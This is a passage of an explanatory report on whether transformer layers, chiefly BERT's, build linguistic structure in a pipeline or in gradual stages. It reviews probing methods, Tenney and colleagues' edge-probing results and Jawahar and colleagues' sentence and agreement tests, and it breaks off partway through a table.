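# Pipeline and staged accounts of how transformer layers build linguistic structure

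## What do the pipeline and staged accounts claim?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a series of steps called layers. Designers choose the network's layout but not what each layer does with language. The network learns that by training on large amounts of text, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Researchers have long asked whether the layers repeat the steps of older language-processing software, which identified each word's part of speech, then the sentence's grammar, then its meaning.

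In the pipeline account, separate groups of layers carry out separate linguistic steps in a fixed order, each using the output of the one before. In the staged account, processing changes gradually with depth, in overlapping phases. In both accounts, early layers mostly reflect surface cues (properties visible in the word string, such as word identity, position or sentence length), and later layers also reflect grammar and meaning. The accounts differ on how sharply the work is divided between layers and whether the later work depends on the earlier work.

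### How a transformer processes a sentence

Before the first layer, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, the model that most of this literature studies, which Google published in 2018, has separate tokens for some common endings such as "-ing". A look-up table then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and the model adds a code for the token's position. At this point the vector for "keys" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

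Each layer has two parts. For every token, attention computes how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from those with high scores. This is the only step that passes information between tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately, expanding it to more dimensions and projecting it back.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of transformers, calls the running total the residual stream: every attention and MLP part takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) gives the update for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, as

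$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP take the same input, whereas in the more usual design the MLP takes the vector that attention has already updated.

In this layout, whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it. Layer 10 can draw on the original word vector as well as the output of layer 9, so the layout does not force a pipeline. But a layer can only use what lower layers have produced, so a computation that needs several successive steps needs several layers. Some progression from simple to complex structure across layers would therefore be unsurprising on either account.

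Transformers also differ in which tokens attention may use. BERT is an encoder. Its attention covers the whole sentence, and its main training task is to fill in hidden words. GPT models are decoders, or next-word predictors. They build each token's vector only from that token and those to its left, and turn the last vector into probabilities for the next word. In a decoder, the vector for "keys" cannot reflect the verb that follows it, so any analysis of the link between the two must use vectors from the verb or later tokens.

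The difference matters because most of the evidence comes from encoders, while most large language models are now decoders (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, reviewed 160 works published between 2018 and October 2024. BERT and its single-language variants appear in 122 of them, GPT-2 and its variants in 13, and Llama, a widely used family of decoders, in none. In papers on this topic, "lower, middle and upper layers" usually refers to the layers of the 12-layer BERT, where López-Otal and colleagues put the boundaries roughly after layers 3 and 7.

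### Surface cues and hierarchical structure

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". An English verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, here "keys". The noun nearest to the verb is "cabinet", so the rule "agree with the most recent noun" would give "is". That rule relies on a surface cue, the order of the words. Choosing "are" for the right reason requires hierarchical structure, the grouping of words into nested phrases. The phrase "to the cabinet" sits inside the subject, so "cabinet" doesn't determine the verb's number. Linguists call a misleading noun of this kind an agreement attractor.

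Linzen and his co-authors trained an LSTM, an earlier type of network that takes in words one after another, to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. On about 1.2 million test sentences from Wikipedia, its error rate was 0.83%. A version that received only the common nouns had an error rate of 4.2%, so around 95% of the cases needed hardly any grammar. The difference was much larger when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. On those sentences, the full network's error rate was 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, compared with 46.4% for the nouns-only version. The nearest-noun rule gets all of these sentences wrong because an attractor differs in number from the subject.

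LSTMs trained only to predict the next word did much worse than the full network, which was trained on verb number itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a follow-up in which such models were nearly perfect when the subject and verb were close together but did substantially worse on sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles".

A correct verb is thus weak evidence of hierarchical structure unless the surface cue favors the wrong verb form. Similarly, a grammatical label that appears in a very early layer may be one that the word string nearly determines.

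### The classical pipeline

Engineers have often built language software as a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. In the sentence "Maria left the keys in Toronto because she was in a hurry", part-of-speech tagging marks "left" as a verb and "keys" as a noun. Parsing identifies "Maria" as the subject and "the keys" as the object. Entity recognition labels "Maria" as a person and "Toronto" as a place. Semantic role labelling identifies who left what. Coreference resolution links "she" to "Maria".

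The tagger runs before the parser because the parser depends on "left" being tagged as a verb here, not an adjective. If the tagger gets "left" wrong, the mistake carries over to every later program.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied this picture to BERT's layers, and the pipeline account takes its name from their title. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object that the classical pipeline is something of a myth. The pioneers of machine translation did discuss separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but they thought each stage should avoid settling ambiguities too soon and pass as many as possible to the next. Niu, Lu and Penn date the strict version to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when engineers relied heavily on formal logic and psycholinguists were arguing that the mind processes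 sentences in separate modules. Its proponents began to qualify it almost at once, and by the end of the 1980s psycholinguists were describing human sentence processing as "incremental", "highly flexible" and "even opportunistic".

The objection makes evidence against a strict pipeline in BERT less significant, because few linguists or early engineers held that position, but it doesn't bear on what BERT's layers do. A loose pipeline, with overlapping steps and late corrections, is hard to distinguish from the staged account. Whether the pipeline account holds up therefore depends on which part of it one tests.

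### Four claims inside the pipeline account

The pipeline account contains at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false. The division is this report's own, as the literature tends not to distinguish them.

1. Order: labels from the early steps, such as word class, become available in lower layers than labels from the late steps, such as coreference.
2. Separation: each step has its own group of layers, and little of the work on that step happens elsewhere.
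3. Dependence: the later steps use the results of the earlier ones, so that damage to the word classes would also damage the parse.
4. No revision: once a layer has produced a result, later layers leave it as it is.

The staged account matches the pipeline account on order, at least as a trend. It predicts a gradual shift from local and concrete information to abstract information, but it doesn't depend on whether, say, semantic roles come before coreference. It contradicts the claim of separation, since it predicts that each kind of information is spread over many layers. It allows dependence but doesn't require it. Later layers may well build on earlier results, but they may also go back to the original word vectors or combine partial results of several kinds. The staged account also contradicts the claim that results stay fixed, because a gradual process should sharpen or overturn early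 guesses as it takes in more context.

Evidence of order alone does little to distinguish the two accounts, and it isn't evidence for their other claims. Suppose coreference becomes available late only because it tends to link distant words, and collecting distant context takes several layers. The late layers could then link "she" to Maria without using a parse, so the order would hold even though coreference didn't depend on syntax.

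Most authors, including Tenney and colleagues, take a position between the two poles. Tenney and colleagues claim that the levels appear in order on average over many sentences, and that syntax is fairly well separated. They also report that semantic information spreads across nearly the whole network and that BERT often revises low-level results in light of higher-level ones, which amounts to rejecting the fourth claim outright. Niu and colleagues are closer to the other pole. They argue that the published data fit equally well with "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information that run in parallel through all the layers, though their own tests still place surface information in the lower layers. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) presents the gradual version as the general empirical picture, in which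 early layers are local and close to the surface and deeper ones are progressively more abstract and hierarchical. It cites the Tenney paper in support, so the same results have served as evidence for both accounts.

### What a probe can show

About three quarters of the works in the López-Otal review use probes, which are small classifiers. The researcher takes sentences that people have labeled, for example with word classes, runs them through the model without changing it, and collects the vectors from one layer. The probe then learns to predict the label from the vector. If it does well on new sentences, the label is readable at that layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. An MLP probe is a small neural network and can pick up more complicated patterns.

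High accuracy can mislead because the probe also learns. With enough examples, it can memorise that "cabinet" is a noun, and then it can label the word correctly even if the vector encodes only the word's identity. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 word classes. "Cabinet" might get the label for past-tense verbs, and would keep it in every sentence. No linguistic knowledge helps with this control task, so a probe that does well on it must be recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

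They tried this on ELMo, a pre-transformer model with two layers that take context into account, and on an untrained network of the same general kind:

| Source of the vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

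On layer 1, the MLP probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe, but its selectivity falls sharply because it also scores 92.8% on the random labels. The comparison between layers is more troubling for the pipeline debate. Word class looks slightly better represented in layer 1 than in layer 2 when measured by accuracy, but layer 2 leads by a wider margin when measured by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1 and that probes rely on it there. If so, part of the evidence that word class "comes early" may only show that the words are still easy to recognise.

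Some papers criticise control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other checks had pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to a faulty assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the ideal solver of a control task is a look-up table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Because memorising words is part of knowing a language, they would always use the strongest probe available.

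These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a score for probes. They matter less when a researcher applies the same probe to every layer and wants to know whether a shortcut explains the differences between layers. Researchers still use controls for this purpose. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two recent decoders and ties the control's random labels to position in a chain of reasoning, because position was the likely shortcut.

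The more radical objection in the Pimentel paper concerns what probes measure in the first place. The natural formal version of "how much the vectors tell us about the label" is mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $T$ is the label, $R$ the vectors and $H$ the uncertainty about the label, before and after seeing the vectors. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no computation on a signal can increase its information about something else. BERT's vectors are a computation on the sentence $S$, so they cannot tell us more about the label than the sentence does. They also cannot tell us less, provided that different sentences always get different vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors:

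$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;S)$$

The two quantities are therefore equal. The argument holds for any layer that keeps sentences distinct. The full set of vectors at layer 20 contains exactly as much information about the parse as the full set at layer 2, or as the string of words.

Before the first layer, a single token's vector holds only one word and its position. But one round of attention can bring in the rest of the context, so this limited starting point gives no reason to expect syntax to arrive in the middle layers and meaning near the top.

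Pimentel and co-authors assumed that different sentences get different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this for decoders in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final-token vector is zero. The proof is about exact values, but computers round numbers, so the team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts across several models and found no two identical vectors at any layer. Their algorithm recovered every token of 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small's vectors. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

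Layers can differ in how easily a probe can extract the label. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading and recommend studying ease of extraction, but they warn that nobody had a satisfactory definition of ease. An encrypted letter contains everything the original did, but the recipient still needs someone to decipher it. Both accounts of the layers make sense as claims about ease of extraction. "Syntax appears in the middle layers" then means that a certain kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, starts to succeed there. A different probe may give a different layer. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an MLP probe on ELMo's first layer found the grammatical parent of a word 92.3% of the time, against 89.0% for a simpler probe on the same vectors.

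Probes can therefore provide evidence about order and separation, subject to the reservations about shortcuts. They can also give hints about revision, since a researcher can track how a probe's prediction for one sentence changes from layer to layer. They cannot establish dependence, because a word's class may be readable at layer 4 even if no later layer uses it. To test for dependence, researchers have to alter the vectors or the layers and see how the model's behavior changes.

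## In what order do linguistic properties become readable in BERT?

In the months before Google released BERT, two groups found that deeper layers of a language network tend to encode higher-level linguistic structure. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, trained recurrent networks on four tasks: dependency parsing, semantic role labelling, translation and language modelling. They then used the vectors at each layer to predict a word's part of speech and the types of the three phrases directly above it in the parse tree. For all four training tasks, deeper layers matched higher positions in the tree.

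Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, compared several bidirectional language model designs and found a similar progression in all of them. The word vectors at the bottom encoded only word form, the lower layers encoded local syntax, and the upper layers encoded longer-range links such as coreference. In both papers, the labels that appeared in later layers also tend to need more of the sentence. For instance, a phrase high in the syntax tree covers more words than a phrase low in it.

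Tenney and colleagues studied this question in both versions of BERT that Google had released, the 12-layer BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large. They presented their results at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2019. Both models are old and small compared with current ones, but most later arguments about the pipeline account start from these measurements.

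### Edge probing

Tenney and a larger group had introduced their method, edge probing, in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). Scores on different linguistic tasks are hard to compare because a tagger produces one label per word, a parser produces a tree, and a coreference system sorts mentions into groups. Edge probing breaks all these tasks into small questions of the same kind. The probe receives one or two spans (stretches of consecutive words) and predicts a label for the span or for the link between the two.

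The BERT paper uses eight tasks. The examples below, except those in the last two rows, come from the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand".

| Task | What the probe receives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | noun |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "thing" and "is" | subject |
| Entities | "Disney" | organisation |
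| Semantic roles | "is" and "The important thing about Disney" | ARG1, here the thing described |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" | yes, same referent |
| Proto-roles | "It" and "endorsed", in a sentence about endorsing a strategy | several properties of the participant, such as being aware of the event |
| Relations | "burst" and "pressure", in a sentence about a burst that pressure caused | cause and effect |

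The sentences for five of the tasks (part of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference) come from one collection, OntoNotes. The dependency, proto-role and relation examples each come from a different collection.

The probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside the spans. To label "thing" as the subject of "is", for example, it uses just the vectors for those two words. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through BERT's attention.

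The probe doesn't have to find the spans, because the annotators supply them. *What do you learn from context?* points out that the probe's scores therefore can't be compared with those of full systems, which have to both find and label the spans. Supplying the spans also limits what the results can show about a pipeline, because a large part of a parser's work is deciding where phrases begin and end. When constituents become readable at some layer, a probe can name the type of a phrase that is already marked, but this doesn't show whether BERT has identified the phrase's boundaries by that layer.

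The probe is a small neural network that compresses the token vectors, takes a weighted average over each span, and passes the result to an MLP that scores every possible label. This makes it more powerful than a linear probe, so Hewitt and Liang's warning about memorised words applies. F1 measures the probe's performance as a percentage that combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

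BERT's own weights stay frozen throughout, so the measurements describe what it learned from its original training. People who use BERT for a practical task usually train the whole model on that task, which could change what each layer encodes.

### Mixing weights

Tenney and colleagues measured the location of each task in two ways. One lets a probe look at all the layers together and records which of them it comes to rely on. For task $\tau$, the probe receives for each token $i$ the vector

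$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Layer 0 is the output of the look-up table, before any attention. The mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to one, and the probe learns them along with its other parameters. The factor $\gamma_\tau$ scales the whole vector. The technique comes from ELMo, the two-layer model in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

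A large weight on layer 14 suggests that the vectors there were especially useful for the task. To summarise the weights in one number, the paper takes their centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by $s$:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

This average can mislead. In a four-layer model, a probe that puts all its weight on layer 2 has a centre of gravity of 2. A probe that spreads its weight evenly over layers 0 to 4 also has a centre of gravity of 2, although it shows no preference at all. The paper therefore also reports how far the weights depart from an even spread, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

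$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\left[(L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the even spread gives 0 and the probe that uses only layer 2 gives $\log 5$, or about 1.6. For BERT-large, an even spread has a centre of gravity of 12, so a task's centre of gravity can be near the middle of the model merely because no layer stands out.

### Expected layer

Mixing weights show which layers a probe finds convenient once it can see everything. They don't show how many layers it needs. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for every depth. The probe $P_\tau^{(0)}$ sees only the look-up vectors, $P_\tau^{(1)}$ sees layers 0 and 1, and so on until $P_\tau^{(L)}$ sees the whole model. For BERT-large that makes 25 probes per task. Each one is tested on sentences that were not in its training data, and the differential score is the gain from adding one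 more layer:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta = \frac{1 \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2 \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + L \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

Suppose a model has four layers, and the probes score 70, 80, 86, 88 and 90 when they can see up to layers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are 10, 6, 2 and 2 points, which add up to 20. The expected layer is

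$$\frac{1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 2}{20} = \frac{36}{20} = 1.8$$

The calculation excludes the 70 points from layer 0. Layer 0 contains no context, so those points include whatever a probe can achieve by memorizing each word's usual label. Excluding them answers part of Hewitt and Liang's objection, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts that use neighboring words. One round of attention is enough to bring in "the" from the previous position, and a probe can learn that a noun often follows it.

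Testing layers one at a time can miss information about a span that is scattered over several layers, or that a lower layer had and a higher one lost. Probes that read all the lower layers can also pick up this information. However, the expected layer then only tracks when a label becomes readable. If part-of-speech information faded after layer 6, the later probes could still read it from layer 6, and the measure would not show the loss.

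The expected layer is an average, so it doesn't show how the gains are spread across layers. Scores of 70, 84, 85, 85 and 90 also give 1.8, since the gains are 14, 1, 0 and 5, but here most of the improvement comes at layer 1 and most of the rest at layer 4, with almost none at layers 2 and 3. The paper calls its statistic a pseudo-expectation because the gains are differences between F1 scores rather than shares of examples. A gain can even be negative if an extra layer makes the probe slightly worse. Still, one can think of the expected layer roughly as the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, averaged over the examples for which context helps.

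### The order in BERT-large

The table lists approximate values for BERT-large. The paper prints the values only in a chart, so small differences are worth checking there before relying on them.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
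| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Ordered by expected layer, the properties broadly follow the classical NLP pipeline in the paper's title. Part of speech comes first, followed by syntax, semantic roles and, much later, coreference.

Tenney and colleagues' published abstract places entity recognition after parsing and before semantic roles, but on both measures entities fall between constituents and dependencies. The abstract's order is therefore right only if "parsing" means labelling constituents. The results section describes a progression from part of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference, and doesn't place entities in it. Another version of the abstract, which Google's research site lists with the paper still "to appear", also leaves entities out of the order.

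Entities become readable about one layer before dependencies. This is at most a minor problem for the pipeline account, since an entity recogniser can work without a parse, but it shows how close some neighboring tasks are. Moving 5% of a task's total gain up by 20 layers would shift its expected layer by the same amount. The gap may also have little to do with the tasks themselves. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the 2019 findings but showed that dependencies can appear to come later than entities only because their examples span more words.

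The centre of gravity supports the order less well. Semantic roles fall slightly below dependencies, and relations and proto-roles drop from the end of the list to just above part of speech. But the five OntoNotes tasks keep the same order on both measures: part of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles, coreference. These tasks all use text from the same collection, so differences between collections can't explain their order. The dependency examples come from a collection of web text, which might partly explain why dependencies don't fit neatly into the order.

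This is reasonable evidence for the claimed order, at least as a trend in one family of models. Coreference is well above the syntactic tasks on both measures. The evidence for the finer steps is weaker. The expected layers for part of speech and constituents are less than half a layer apart in a 24-layer model, and Niu, Lu and Penn later questioned the order on statistical grounds.

### Concentrated and spread-out tasks

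The evidence for separation is mixed. For the syntactic tasks, both the mixing weights and the gains are concentrated in fairly few layers, while semantic information tends to spread across the model. Relations and proto-roles are the extreme cases, with nearly even mixing weights and scores that keep improving through nearly all the layers. Their centres of gravity, 12.8 and 12.7, are close to the 12 that an even spread would give, so these values don't show that BERT handles relations earlier than constituents.

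Tenney and colleagues offer two possible explanations. BERT may have trouble forming the right abstractions for these tasks, or semantic information may be inherently harder to localise. The design of the tasks could also contribute. Proto-role labelling combines many separate questions, such as whether a participant was aware of the event and whether it still existed afterwards. Even if each question were answerable from its own narrow range of layers, the combined result could look flat across layers.

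Many entities need so little context that the probe labels them correctly in very early layers, which keeps the expected layer low. But the score keeps rising slowly in higher layers, perhaps because some entities require finer distinctions, such as between a city and an organisation named after it. A single number such as 4.6 therefore doesn't describe either the easy majority or the difficult remainder very well.

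The two measures also give different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, but the mixing weights peak in layers 9 to 20. For dependencies, for example, the expected layer is about a quarter of the way up the model, while the centre of gravity is a little past the middle.

The paper attributes the early gains to shortcuts that let a probe guess many labels from shallow statistics after a layer or two, even if the hard examples need many more layers. It also finds that the largest mixing weights tend to fall on, or just after, the last layers that improve the score. The residual stream plausibly explains this. Information that BERT adds for the easy examples can stay in the stream, so a layer high enough for the hard examples can work for the easy ones too. Because the probe uses one set of weights for all examples, training would then favor that higher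 layer. On this reading, the expected layer is closer to where a label first becomes readable, while the center of gravity is closer to where it is most readable.

The statement "BERT does syntax in its middle layers" is about right when judged by mixing weights, but gains in score show that much of the syntax is readable well before the middle.

BERT-base shows the same general order as BERT-large in half as many layers. The pattern stretches with the model's depth, so it finishes at a later layer in BERT-large. This fits poorly with a strict pipeline in which each step takes a fixed number of layers, because BERT-large should then complete the early steps at the same layers as BERT-base. A gradual process that uses whatever depth is available would better explain the stretching.

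The comparison isn't conclusive, because late gains raise the expected layer more in a deeper model. If 90% of a task's gain came at layer 2 in both models and the remaining 10% at the top layer, the expected layer would be 3.0 in BERT-base and 4.2 in BERT-large. The stretching is also compatible with a looser pipeline, whose steps expand to fill the model.

Tenney and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and limit it to one kind of encoder. They leave open whether the trends hold in other models. Researchers have since studied that question in newer models. Tenney and colleagues also note that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it, so they recommend combining probes with studies of the model's behavior.

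### "He smoked Toronto" and "China Today"

The averages don't show whether individual sentences go through the steps in order. Because the five OntoNotes tasks cover the same sentences, Tenney and colleagues could follow a single sentence through BERT-base and compare the probes' predictions at each depth. Most words are uninteresting for this purpose ("the", for example, gets the same tag at every layer), so they searched for sentences with more than one ambiguous label. They counted a label as ambiguous if even the option with the highest average score across the layers did not score very high.

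One of these sentences begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Tenney and colleagues used the stock version of BERT that converts all text to lower case. "Toronto" here is a sports team, but the word usually names a city, and probes on the lowest layers label it as a place. Their poster for the paper shows that the probe for semantic roles has settled on ARG1, here the one who gets "smoked", by layer 2 or 3. The entity label then changes from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7.

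On average, entity types become readable before semantic roles, but here the role becomes readable before the correct entity type. Tenney and colleagues take this to mean that BERT uses the role to correct the entity type, much as people do when they reason that one can't smoke a city in the playoffs. But the timing alone doesn't show that the role caused the correction. "Playoffs" and "hits" are also strong clues, and attention could bring them into the vector for "toronto" without using semantic roles. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing the role information and checking whether the entity label still changes.

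The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is the name of a broadcaster. In lower case, "today" looks like an ordinary reference to time, and probes on the lowest layers label it as a common noun, a date and a modifier of time. These labels are consistent with each other but all wrong. The part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changes to organisation in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, ARG0, the label for the one who does the blacking out, becomes a serious candidate for the semantic role.

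The corrections in this sentence follow the classical order, from word class to entity to role. But a strict pipeline couldn't produce this sequence, because each of the lower steps first gives a wrong answer and then changes it.

Sentences like these led Tenney and colleagues to conclude that BERT can depart from the pipeline order and revise low-level decisions, contrary to the fourth claim of the pipeline account. But a low layer has gathered little context, so a probe that reads "toronto" there may just predict the word's most common label. The change at layer 4 or 5 could therefore be a revision or BERT's first decision about the word. The predictions at different depths also come from separately trained probes. Either way, the label read from a low layer isn't final.

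It is unclear how common such reversals are. BERT "often" adjusts the order according to the published abstract, but "occasionally" according to the version on Google's research site. There is no count in the paper to show which word is right, and Tenney and colleagues picked their examples from sentences they had already selected for ambiguity.

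## Where does word order give way to hierarchical structure?

Most of the labels in Tenney and colleagues' tests correlate with surface cues, so a probe that succeeds in a low layer may not be relying on anything like a parse. Three papers from 2019 tried to separate word order from structure in BERT, for example by using sentences in which the first noun isn't the subject. Researchers have since repeated one of these experiments, which recovered whole parse trees, in models that predict the next word.

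### Ten tests on whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, used ten tests from SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors. For each layer of BERT-base, they trained a classifier on one vector per sentence, taken from a special token at the start of the input that receives information from the other tokens through attention. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. Guessing gives about 50% on bigram shift and the five semantic tests.

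| Group | Test | What the classifier has to decide | Layer 1 | Best score | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | roughly how long the sentence is | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | Word content | which word from a fixed list it contains | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | how many levels its parse tree has | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
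| Syntactic | Top constituents | which large phrases it consists of, in order | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Bigram shift | whether someone has swapped two neighboring words | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Semantic | Tense | past or present | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Semantic | Subject number | whether the main subject is singular or plural | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
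| Semantic | Object number | the same for the main object | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | Odd man out | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Semantic | Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses have changed places | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT has surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The claim about surface information holds up well, since both surface tests peak by layer 4 and no other test peaks before layer 6. The boundary between syntax and semantics is much less clear. Subject number (semantic) and tree depth (syntactic) both peak at layer 6, and tense (semantic) and bigram shift (syntactic) both peak at layer 9. On average, the syntactic tests peak at layer 7.3 and the semantic tests at 8.6, but most of that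 gap comes from one semantic test, odd man out.

Part of the problem is how the tests are grouped. To tell whether the main subject is plural, a classifier first has to identify the subject, which is a question of grammar. Niu, Lu and Penn consider the same scores compatible with their parallel stripes. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) reports that in a larger set of 68 tests, the order across BERT's 12 layers also didn't necessarily follow the traditional levels of linguistic analysis.

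Some of the peaks are also close to arbitrary. Layer 9 scores highest on tense, for example, but accuracy stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12.

Surface information becomes harder to read in later layers, as scores for sentence length fall at every layer after the third, though never by more than 5 points at a time. A BERT with random weights scores about 91% or higher in all 12 layers, so depth alone doesn't cause the decline. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the trained model stores more complex information at the expense of simple properties such as length.

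This may be true only of the vector tested, which belongs to the special token. One of BERT's training tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another, uses this vector from the top layer. Training could have removed sentence length from the vector while leaving it readable in the word vectors. The early scores have a similar limitation. The word content score jumps from 24.9% to 65.0% between layers 1 and 2, presumably because the special token has collected little of the sentence after one round of attention.

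Structural information rises unevenly across layers. Accuracy on top constituents stays at about 71% in layers 2 to 4, then rises to 81.3% at layer 5. Accuracy on bigram shift improves by 5 to 10 points at each of layers 2 to 5, and by less than 4 points at any later layer.

### Short phrases and distant subjects

In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues found phrase information in much lower layers. They took 3,000 short phrases labeled by type, such as the verb phrase "to demonstrate", and 500 stretches of text that aren't phrases. For each one, they combined the vectors of its first and last tokens, and an algorithm sorted the results into ten clusters without using the type labels. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), the clusters matched the phrase types at 0.38 for layer 1, 0.20 for layer 6 and 0.19 for layer 12.

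They take this to mean that lower layers capture phrases and higher layers dilute that information. But the first and last words of a short phrase nearly determine its type. A phrase that starts with "to" and ends with a verb is almost certainly a verb phrase, and recognizing this doesn't require a parse tree. The match at layer 1 could therefore come from surface cues. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because clustering responds only to the largest differences between vectors. A trained classifier can still recover phrase type after it stops being one of those differences.

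The agreement experiment is a better test of structure. Jawahar and colleagues took sentences from Linzen and colleagues' collection, masked the verb, and trained a classifier on the vector at the masked position to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They grouped the results by the number of attractors, the misleading nouns between subject and verb.

| Attractors | Average distance from subject to verb | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
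|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40.4 | 53.0 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 62.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 33.0 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 30.1 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 46.4 |

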